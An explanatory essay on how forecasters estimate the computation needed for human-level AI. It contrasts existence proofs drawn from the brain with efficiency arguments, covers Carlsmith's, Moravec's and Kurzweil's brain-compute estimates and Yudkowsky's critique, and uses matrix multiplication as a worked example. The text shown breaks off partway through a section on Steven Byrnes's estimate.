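# Existence proofs and efficiency arguments in forecasts of how much computation AI will need

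## What is the difference between showing a task is possible and showing it can be done cheaply?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on an estimate of how much computation a machine would need to do human intellectual work. No such machine exists yet to measure, so forecasters look first to the human brain, which already does this work. Other technologies offer looser evidence. For example, an electronic calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the machinery in a human brain, so some people suspect that machines could do the rest of our thinking with little computation too.

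Both kinds of evidence appear in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Shulman is an independent researcher who has thought about the effects of cheap, capable AI for about twenty years. To estimate how much machine labour the sunlight reaching Earth could power, he supposes computers and robots "at least as good as biology". He takes this to be possible "because it's been done" by brains and bodies. Later, explaining why decades of faster computers did so little for economic growth, he says that machines overtook people early on at long runs of exact arithmetic, with "an incredibly small amount of computation compared to the human brain". People once worked as "computers", doing such sums for wages, but those jobs have gone because a machine now does the work of millions of such clerks for almost nothing.

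Two remarks, that brains show intelligence is possible and that arithmetic shows machines need far less computation than brains, do not together establish that machine intelligence should need little computation. That conclusion needs a further argument. Shulman does not draw it, and his sunlight calculation needs only the remark about biology.

### Existence proofs and efficiency arguments

The remark about biology is an *existence proof*, an argument that uses a working example to show that something is possible with a given amount of resources. Human brains do the work of engineers and doctors on about 20 watts, so 20 watts is enough for at least one arrangement of matter. This is a deduction from a single case, so examining more brains would not strengthen it.

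The deduction gives an *upper bound*, an amount known to be enough. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the brain's computation, illustrates this with a bridge in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Suppose you want to build a bridge and know of only one other, made of brick. You count its bricks and get 100,000. You now know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you know very little about the fewest you could use, because you studied one bridge and not the theory of bridges. Establishing a *lower bound*, an amount below which success is impossible, requires a different argument. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is sufficient than that it is strictly required.

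An *efficiency argument* is an argument that a task could be done with much less computation than the known example uses. Shulman's remark about arithmetic can be developed into one. The support for such an argument has to be indirect, because the more efficient mind does not exist yet.

One way to argue that a task can be done efficiently is by analogy with other technologies, such as the calculator. Such analogies can also support higher estimates of the computation needed. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, wrote a widely read forecast in 2020 that used the brain as its starting point. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, Cotra thought a machine would probably need more computation to learn than a growing child does, partly because human inventions tend to compare poorly with their natural counterparts.

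Another way is to find specific waste in the known example, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) does for the brain. Neurons are slow, so the brain compensates by running enormous numbers of them in parallel, which is a poor substitute for speed. A processor that performs 1,000 operations per second in sequence can imitate 1,000 units that each perform one operation per second, but the units cannot in general imitate the processor, because many calculations contain steps that depend on the result of the step before. Neurons are also noisy, and precise parts can imitate noisy ones much more easily than the reverse. Finally, brains use energy to pump ions back across neurons' membranes so that the neurons can fire again.

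These points concern different resources. Ion pumping uses energy, but a chip without ions to pump might still have to perform just as many calculations. The points about speed and noise do affect the number of calculations, and they make it plausible that a better design than the brain could exist. They don't establish how much better it would be, and a list of the brain's faults isn't enough to build it. Yudkowsky himself claims only that builders who really knew what they were doing could make a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

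### Units of computation and energy

*Compute* is the amount of calculation a computer performs or can perform. Its basic unit is the *FLOP*, or floating point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format resembling scientific notation. Multiplying two four-digit numbers is one FLOP, and might take a person with pencil and paper a minute.

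*FLOP/s* means FLOP per second, a measure of speed. Carlsmith gives two reference points from 2020. A V100, a chip for AI work that cost about $10,000, performed up to 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed roughly 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so Fugaku was between three and four orders of magnitude faster than the chip.

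People often confuse FLOP/s with FLOP. FLOP/s is like a car's speed, and FLOP is like the distance it has covered. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. One V100 at full speed would take about thirty years to do that much computation, and a thousand would take eleven or twelve days to do the same amount.

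Energy has a similar pair of units. A *joule* is about the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre, and a *watt* is one joule per second. The brain's 20 watts correspond to about 400 kilocalories of food a day. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* compares the brain's power use to a small light bulb's. Frontier, a supercomputer that performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, uses 20 megawatts according to NIST, the US standards institute, which is as much power as a million brains use.

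The brain is a very firm existence proof when stated in watts and a much weaker one in FLOP/s, because instruments can measure its power consumption but not its FLOP/s. Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so any figure is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same job. NIST credits the brain with the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations per second, while Carlsmith's study for Open Philanthropy concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) warns that giving a nervous system a speed in FLOP/s is "at least not trivial", and may be a mistake altogether.

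### The brain in numbers

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). In infants, the brain uses closer to half of the body's energy.

Most of the signalling that neuroscientists study passes between *neurons*, cells that send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. The textbook count for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a 2009 study of four men's brains and found that such a small sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women's brains gives 61 to 73 billion. These differences hardly matter for estimates made in powers of ten, and forecasters usually round to 10¹¹. The number of *synapses*, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal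 to another, is less certain. Carlsmith puts it between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

Single neurons are slow and imprecise. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo, in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), puts the fastest firing at about 1,000 spikes per second, while a personal computer performs some 10 billion basic operations per second. Most neurons fire far less often, and Carlsmith's preferred average is 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Luo also estimates that the quantities neurons signal vary by a few percent, so their precision is 1 in 100 at best, while a 32-bit number in a computer distinguishes more than four billion values.

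A professional tennis player can see a 160-mile-per-hour serve, run to the right spot and hit the ball back within a few hundred milliseconds. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that any task a brain completes on such timescales can involve no more than about 100 steps in sequence. Luo attributes what the brain achieves in so few steps to parallelism. Each neuron receives signals from about 1,000 others and sends signals to about as many, so the brain does many computations at once. Parallelism also offsets some of the imprecision of individual neurons. A neuron that averages 100 independent noisy inputs, each accurate to 1 part in 100, gets a result accurate to about 1 part in 1,000.

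Luo and Yudkowsky start from nearly the same facts. Luo thinks parallelism is why the brain does so well on so little power, while Yudkowsky thinks it is an inefficient way to make up for slow parts. Both can be right, because a design can make excellent use of bad components and still perform worse than a design with better ones.

### Running, training and searching for a design

"The compute needed for human-level AI" can mean at least three things. *Running compute* is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system. *Training compute* is the total FLOP used to produce that system by learning. The third is the search for a design, which comes before both and includes all the work of finding out what sort of system to train and how.

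Running an AI model, training it and searching for its design each have a human counterpart. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. The counterpart of training is growing up, which Cotra counted as the 32 years from birth to a mature adult. At 20 watts, that takes about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly half the electricity an American household uses in a year. The counterpart of the design search is evolution, which produced many kinds of nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra's estimates of the computation in a lifetime of learning and in evolution differ by about thirteen orders of magnitude, so a forecast depends heavily on which one the forecaster takes as the model for building an AI.

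AI companies pay for experiments, final training runs and running the finished models. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D computing that year, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated that final runs made up about 23% and 12% of this spending, respectively. Final runs may account for a higher share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

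Denain and Wu add that a company behind the leaders can reduce the work of searching, for example by learning that something is possible and concentrating on it. An existence proof can therefore shorten a search even when it contains no instructions. The brain may have done this for AI research as a whole, though nobody can say how much work it saved.

Popular comparisons often confuse the resources needed to run a system with those needed to create it. For example, they set a 20-watt brain beside a data centre that draws many megawatts while it trains a model. Carlsmith notes that even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a system as capable as the brain, creating and training that system remains a substantial further problem. The two requirements are connected, however, because training consists largely of running the system over and over. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for instance, played about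 5 million games of Go in training. An estimate of the brain's running compute can therefore help estimate training compute, which was Open Philanthropy's main reason for wanting a brain estimate.

### Why forecasters want the number

The supply of compute is fairly easy to track. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity for AI had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and Epoch's figures for individual companies show Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If someone also knew how much compute human-level AI required, they could estimate when it would arrive, a step Alexander calls "simple division".

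As a rough example, suppose training required 10³⁵ FLOP, which is near the middle of Cotra's range and twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Forecasters usually count *effective compute*, which combines the growth in hardware with *algorithmic progress*, the fall in the compute needed for a fixed result as methods improve. By Alexander's account, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years. Effective compute actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, a rate that shortens the time to about 12 years. Most of the difference came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year and which turned out to be about 200%.

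Alexander concludes that the method was sound but one input was badly off. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, argues that estimating the compute required is the hard part of such a forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the compute requirement is not a single number. He argued that the date when AI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how fast knowledge of AI advances, and how much compute a builder needs at each level of knowledge. People can graph the supply of compute, but he thought they knew almost nothing about how the need for it falls as knowledge grows. The *minimum requirement* for a task is the least compute with which any possible design could do it, while the *present requirement* is the least compute with which people know how to do it at a given date. Successful existence proofs and efficiency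 arguments show only that the minimum requirement lies below some level. Brains ran on 20 watts in 1950, as they do now, but engineers in 1950 could not have built one with any amount of hardware. Cotra tried to estimate the present requirement, using the brain to guess how much training compute the methods of 2020 would need and then projecting how fast better methods would reduce that amount.

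## What does one working example prove about the computation required?

### The argument in symbols

A few symbols make it easier to see how the brain bears on the present requirement. For the task of doing what a human brain does, let C_min be the minimum requirement in running compute, C_known(t) the present requirement at date t, and C_brain a level of compute that is enough to match the brain. Three statements connect them:

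- C_min ≤ C_brain. If C_brain is enough for one design, the best possible design needs no more.
- C_min ≤ C_known(t), at every date. Any method people know is one of the possible methods, so it can't need less than the best of them.
- AI arrives when the compute available to builders reaches C_known(t).

A forecast of dates depends on the third statement, which doesn't include C_brain. The first two statements don't help, because each establishes only that C_min is no larger than another quantity. If you know only that Ann is no taller than Bob or Carol, you can't tell whether Bob is taller than Carol.

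Suppose C_brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and C_min is 10¹² FLOP/s. The best design engineers know might need 10¹³ FLOP/s, a hundredth of C_brain, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 100,000 times C_brain. Or they might know no design that works at any scale, as in 1950, so C_known(t) would be infinite. The brain's existence is compatible with all three cases.

Now suppose someone shows that C_min is really 10⁹, a million times below C_brain. C_min is only a lower bound on C_known(t), so this wouldn't show that AI is closer than it looked. Before the discovery, C_known(t) could have been anything from 10¹² upwards, and now it can be anything from 10⁹ upwards. The discovery doesn't lower the top of the range. It does mean that methods have more room to improve in the long run, but it doesn't show how quickly people will find the improvements.

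### Bricks, steel and neurons

Carlsmith's old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, but a cleverly designed arch would perhaps need only 30,000. Masons who know only how to pile up solid causeways might need a million, even if they can see the old bridge. If they can take it apart and copy it, they need only 100,000, because they then know how to build it as well as how many bricks it takes. Nobody can yet copy a brain this way, so forecasters have a figure for the computation it uses but don't know how to build a system that works as efficiently.

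Forecasters don't have an exact count of the brain's computation. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith considers a builder who has only bricks and must work out how many would do the job of the steel in an old bridge. The question of how many bricks the bridge is "equivalent" to has no single answer until the builder says more about what he wants to know. The brain poses the same problem because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. The minimum computation needed, C_min, cannot exceed the amount that matches the brain, C_brain, because C_brain is enough by definition. But any particular number for C_brain is an estimate and could be too low.

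The size of the underestimate is a matter of judgement. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character Humbali points out that the brain is the only existence proof of general intelligence. He suggests that the only way to build another general intelligence may be to simulate the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter, which would take far more compute than counting spikes implies. Yudkowsky replies that copying a particular person might need that much detail, but he finds it wildly implausible that thinking depends on every one of those chemical movements, with no simplification possible.

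Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tries four ways of estimating an amount of computation that would be enough to match the brain. He warns that none of them is a direct guide to the minimum, because the most efficient ways of doing a task need not resemble those of the brain or current AI systems. He gives probabilities for the compute that one type of brain model would need, but not for the minimum, since he says that would require answering further questions.

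The minimum also depends on the machine's other resources, such as memory. With an absurdly large memory, a machine could store the right response to every possible situation in a table and look up each answer with almost no arithmetic, so it would need close to zero FLOP/s. Carlsmith excludes this case by assuming that the machine has enough memory and bandwidth to make full use of its processors, but not an unrealistic amount of either. C_min means very little without the same restriction.

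### Yudkowsky's three factors

According to Yudkowsky, when AI arrives depends on how much compute is available and how much is currently required. The requirement depends on how much people know and how much compute they need given that knowledge, both of which are unknown. He separates these two unknowns in an imagined argument with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power.

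The compute that AI requires at date t is C_known(t) = f(K(t)), where K(t) is the state of knowledge at that date and f converts a level of knowledge into a compute requirement. Available compute rises over time, and f(K(t)) falls because people rarely lose knowledge once they have it. AI arrives when the two lines cross. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to predict that AI will come eventually, but dating the crossing requires both lines, and he knows of no sensible way to measure K(t) and no way to graph f.

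He also denies that biology can fill the gap. The human brain is one data point about how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution works very differently from an engineer. Yudkowsky gives two extreme cases to show how widely f might vary. In 1960, he suggests, people knew so little that their most efficient way to build AI, given an unlimited computer, might have been a vast evolutionary tournament among programs. At the other extreme, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Someone who knew the brain's exact FLOP/s would still not know where today's engineers stand between these extremes.

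Yudkowsky uses energy as an analogy to argue that such comparisons are worth little. Nobody expects AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Chips and neurons use energy so differently that the comparison is useless for forecasting. Yudkowsky argues that AI systems and brains will use computation just as differently, and that comparing them in FLOP/s seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either uses computation.

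The parallel between wattage and FLOP/s is imperfect because FLOP/s at least measures calculation, while a watt can power a lot of useful calculation or none. A forecaster could therefore treat the brain's FLOP/s as weak evidence and give its wattage no weight. But using the FLOP/s figure as evidence about C_known(t) requires an assumption about engineers, which we can't get from the brain alone.

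People have measured a present requirement falling in chess. In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compares Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with a much later program, Stockfish 8. With Stockfish 8's algorithms, someone could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less compute, so better methods cut C_known(t) for that standard of play by the same factor.

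By contrast, Christiano found that the old algorithms basically can't reach the 2015 standard of play, however much hardware they get. For practical purposes, C_known(t) for that standard was infinite until someone found better algorithms, and a graph of computer speeds would not have shown when that would happen.

Yudkowsky calls brain-based figures both useless and predictably too high. He raises the weakness in this position himself, through a character in the dialogue who represents Open Philanthropy and objects that he should pick one. He answers the objection well for Moravec's figure, which he says was too high as an estimate of C_min and useless as a guide to C_known(t). For the 2020 forecast, he concedes that the objection is partly fair and separates his two criticisms. He thinks the method provides very little information about when AI will arrive. Separately, his own view of the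 field leads him to expect AI earlier than forecast.

### The premise that would connect brains to engineering

The imagined Moravec reasonably replies that evolution, a blind process, stumbled on general intelligence with roughly this much computing power. Once engineers have as much, he argues, it shouldn't be that hard for them to work out how to arrange it. Yudkowsky also argues on Moravec's behalf that engineers are not so incompetent compared with biology that they would need more than one or two orders of magnitude of extra compute.

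In symbols, this premise is C_known(t) ≤ 100 × C_brain, at least by the time that much compute is available. If the premise holds, an estimate of C_brain would put an upper limit on the present requirement. Yudkowsky answers that the same reasoning should have applied to simpler animals. If engineers could match evolution once they had the hardware, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer than they did to the vision and agility of a spider.

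The AI safety researchers Mark Xu and Vanessa Kosoy worked out a more careful version in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Kosoy had asked whether old methods could match new ones if they had more hardware, and whether chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that replied by simple rules, could ever compete with GPT-3. Xu answered that more compute improves each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which returns diminish steeply. He thought one of the main benefits of a new algorithm was a larger range, so performance can keep improving as hardware does.

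Kosoy pointed out that this picture assumes people find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available. If so, the brain's compute is an upper bound on what engineers will need. They will match the brain when they have equal compute if evolution found the best algorithm, and earlier if it found a worse one. In a footnote, Kosoy added that evolution must also have been unable to discover algorithms that people can't.

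So inferring a limit on C_known(t) from C_brain requires two assumptions about engineers. The first is that they can find a design at least as good as the brain's. This could be false if hundreds of millions of years of trial and error produced something that human research would never find. The second is that they find it promptly. If they needed a century of work after the hardware arrived, C_brain would limit C_known(t) only after that century.

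Kosoy also offered some evidence against the combined assumptions. By 2021, when the exchange took place, computers had already passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, but there was no human-level AI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that Moravec had treated cheap compute as a prerequisite, and that serious research can start only once the hardware exists and then takes time to produce results. Kosoy answered that the delay should be short if Xu was right. The disagreement is hard to settle because Moravec's figure for the brain might have been too low, in which case nobody had yet tested the premise.

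### Matrix multiplication and the search for a minimum

Nobody knows C_min for human thought, but in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how fast the minimum grows for a much simpler task, multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Each entry can itself be a block of numbers, so one can use the same method to multiply the blocks, and the smaller blocks inside them.

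A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be halved ten times, so multiplying two of them takes 8¹⁰ multiplications (about 1.07 billion) with the schoolbook method and 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) with Strassen's. For two n × n matrices, Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 operations. The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, written ω, is the lowest power of n that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

Every faster method is an existence proof and lowers the upper bound on ω. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of increasingly refined methods brought that bound down to about 2.371 by 2024. The lower bound barely moved. The product of two matrices has n² entries and any method must produce all of them, so ω is at least 2. The strongest further results showed only that any method needs more than some constant multiple of n² operations,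 such as 2.5n², which doesn't change the exponent.

Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described that exponent as the goal and reported that opinions about it come down to "a sense of how the world should be".

On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. The proof established that methods this fast exist without constructing any of them. For a few weeks, then, mathematicians were in much the same position as someone who knows that brains work and has no idea how to build one. At the end of the month, Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied an explicit method. His basic step obtains c + 2 useful results from only c multiplications of polynomials, at the price of making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating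 it enough times gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this comes to about 2.37, and for c = 100 to about 2.26. As c grows, it approaches 9/4. Pass still calls the algorithm "galactic", because its enormous fixed overhead outweighs the savings on any matrix a real computer could handle. People had learned that the minimum was lower than anyone had been able to show, but this didn't change how their computers multiplied matrices.

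Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that no combination of the ingredients in OpenAI's October proof could go below 9/4. Their result did not rule out going lower with different ingredients.

OpenAI answered that question on 24 November with a proof that ω is exactly 9/4. The proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. It supposes that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. One could then use that algorithm to repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. A separate proof sets a limit on how little computation these networks can use, and repeated compression would break that limit, so no such algorithm exists. OpenAI checked the value of the exponent with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The main proof runs to 111 pages and relies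 on companion papers.

The minimum for a matrix of a given size is still uncertain. Maier reports that the paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for a matrix with n rows. For 1,024 rows that is about 3 million, roughly 95 times fewer than Strassen's method uses. The true minimum could lie anywhere between the two.

The researchers who expected 2 had made a kind of efficiency argument. They correctly believed that better methods were possible, but misjudged how much better the best would be. The claim that a mind could run on less compute than a brain is safer than theirs because it requires only that some improvement be possible. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, that the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. Anyone who estimates the size of the improvement, as he does, risks the same kind of error as the researchers who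 expected 2.

There appears to be no comparable lower bound for general intelligence. Carlsmith looks only for amounts of computation that are enough. A proof that some amount is required would need an exact definition of the task. For matrices, the statement that OpenAI checked in Lean lists the permitted operations, counts each as one unit, and specifies exactly what the output must equal. Nobody has a definition like that for "any cognitive task a human can do". Some lower bound must exist, since a machine at least has to read a question and write an answer, but it is no more informative than the n² bound that mathematicians had from the start.

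## How much computation does the brain use while it runs?

No instrument can measure the brain's FLOP/s, so researchers estimate it by counting events in the brain, such as spikes arriving at synapses, and then deciding how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one. The second step is harder because it depends on how much detail matters. If a spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage, one addition is enough. If the chemistry behind that change matters too, the same spike might require a thousand operations. The earlier estimates that Carlsmith collected mostly fall between 10¹² and 10²¹ operations per second.

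### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's best-known estimate doesn't involve counting spikes. He looked for a piece of the brain whose job computers could already do, and chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, explains, a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina should therefore take:

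10⁶ fibres × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he scaled this up from the retina to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the estimate rose to 10¹⁴.

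The scaling from retina to brain is shaky. Moravec's 1998 chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would make the estimate for the brain 10¹² rather than 10¹³. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith considers scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and gets factors from 10³ to 10⁶. Moravec's retina figure then implies anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

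The retina figure may also be too low. Besides detecting edges and movement, retinas anticipate motion, adapt to different light levels and signal when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately also need far more computation. Carlsmith estimates that they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a brain. He gives these numbers little weight, partly because such networks may do much more arithmetic than the task requires.

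Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, rather than simulate each neuron. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

### Counting signals at synapses

The more common approach is to count signals. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He called this "conservatively high" because of the 200 calculations per second, a figure Carlsmith traces to the five milliseconds a connection needs to reset. That makes it closer to a maximum rate than an average.

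Carlsmith's *mechanistic method* uses the same kind of multiplication with a much lower rate. Spikes cost energy, and he relies on an estimate by Lennie (2003) that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The brain's energy supply therefore limits how often neurons can fire, which is the main reason Carlsmith's average is only 0.1 to 1 spike per second. His low and high estimates for signalling at synapses are:

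10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough if a spike's only important effect is to raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. Studies suggest that each synapse stores only a few bits, and Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. The allowance of 100 FLOP covers a more elaborate model, in which the effect of a spike builds up and fades over 20 milliseconds. That model takes about 40 FLOP, which leaves some room for anything he has missed.

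This calculation counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. That makes the total much lower, because synapses are idle most of the time. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and that number would have to be multiplied by the FLOP in each update.

A simulation of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. Although the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, this computation can still matter because a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, whether or not it fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The top of that range is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of the currents that produce a spike. He expects many computational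 neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

The computation needed for learning and for the brain's remaining signals is harder to estimate. Learning changes the strength of synapses. Carlsmith thinks the computation for this plausibly fits within the same range, but calls it a significant source of uncertainty. The remaining signals include hormones and other chemicals that spread through tissue, and the activity of cells that aren't neurons. He thinks these may matter for what the brain can do without adding much computation, because most are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

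### How complicated is one neuron?

Recent estimates of the computation needed to run simple neuron models support Carlsmith's range. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) estimates that the simplest spiking neuron model needs about 5 FLOP per update, with an update every millisecond, and that a richer model needs about 28 FLOP every tenth of a millisecond. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 5 × 10¹⁴ and roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

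But a real neuron may do much more than these models do. Its *dendrites*, the branches that receive signals, contain NMDA receptors, which can set off a strong local response when several neighbouring inputs arrive together. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of one such neuron. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) notes that their network needed five hidden layers to imitate the neuron with its NMDA receptors, but only one without them. Carlsmith estimates that using a network of this kind for every neuron could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, 10,000 times the top of his range.

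That is a weak reason to raise the range so far, because the network's size shows only that one way of imitating the neuron takes a lot of computation, and other ways may take much less. Carlsmith also cites work by Ujfalussy and colleagues on a detailed model of another type of cortical neuron. They predicted the cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying a single nonlinear function to the total.

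How well a simple model predicts also depends on what the observer can see. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) shows this with an artificial neuron that has two branches with three inputs each. The neuron fires with a probability of 6%, which rises by 40 percentage points for each branch whose three inputs are all active. An observer who sees all six inputs, but can only add up their separate effects, captures 55% of the information they carry about whether the neuron will fire. Adding captures 81% of the information available to an observer who sees only a summary of each branch, and 99% of that available to one who sees only a single summary of the whole cell. The neuron is equally complicated in all three cases, but the summaries leave out most of the evidence of its complexity.

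Recordings can make neurons look simple. Dehghani discusses a recent analysis in which direct, additive dependencies on relatively few other neurons explained more than 90% of the variability in a neuron's output in mice, and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*. By Dehghani's argument, the mouse result can't establish that the cell's internal computation is simple, though it is encouraging for anyone who hopes to model brains with little computation. The number of FLOP needed per neuron remains about as uncertain as it was in 2020.

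### Vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method and uses three others mainly as checks. The *functional method* generalises Moravec's. Carlsmith applies it to the retina and also to the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate.

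To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith assumes, as his middle guesses, that 1% of the visual cortex performs this sort of task and that the classifier would need 100 times more computation to match human vision. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so these guesses imply 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. His most demanding assumptions give 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls the guesses "very made-up", but takes the results as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

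The *limit method* starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. The Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase a bit, implies that an idealised computer with that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s, or about 10²¹ at eight-bit precision. Matching the brain could still require more, since the brain doesn't have to work by erasing bits the way a FLOP does. Carlsmith nevertheless gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required, partly because several experts told him that the requirement was far lower.

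The *communication method* compares how quickly brains and computers move information around. Paul Christiano made a loose estimate of the brain's communication capacity and found it comparable or inferior to that of a V100 chip, which might suggest that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less is enough. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses *traversed edges per second*, a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through an enormous random network. If each synapse is a link and each spike crosses it once, the brain's score is:

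1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second

Eight top supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each graph edge they could traverse per second. Applying this ratio to the brain gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith hasn't vetted either estimate. The second is also only partly independent of the mechanistic method, because both start with the same product of synapses and spikes. The second estimate then multiplies this by a number that describes how engineers balance supercomputers, whereas Carlsmith multiplies it by the arithmetic a synapse might need. The second estimate is mainly useful as a separate requirement, because a computer that simulates the brain connection by connection has to carry all those signals, however fast its processors are. In 2014 the best supercomputer on this measure, Sequoia, reached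 2.3 × 10¹³ edges per second, near the bottom of the brain's range.

### Could one graphics card be enough?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks Carlsmith is too cautious. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asks what it would take to run a machine that does science as well as John von Neumann, a few years after people learn how to build one. He gives a 75% chance that a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, would be enough.

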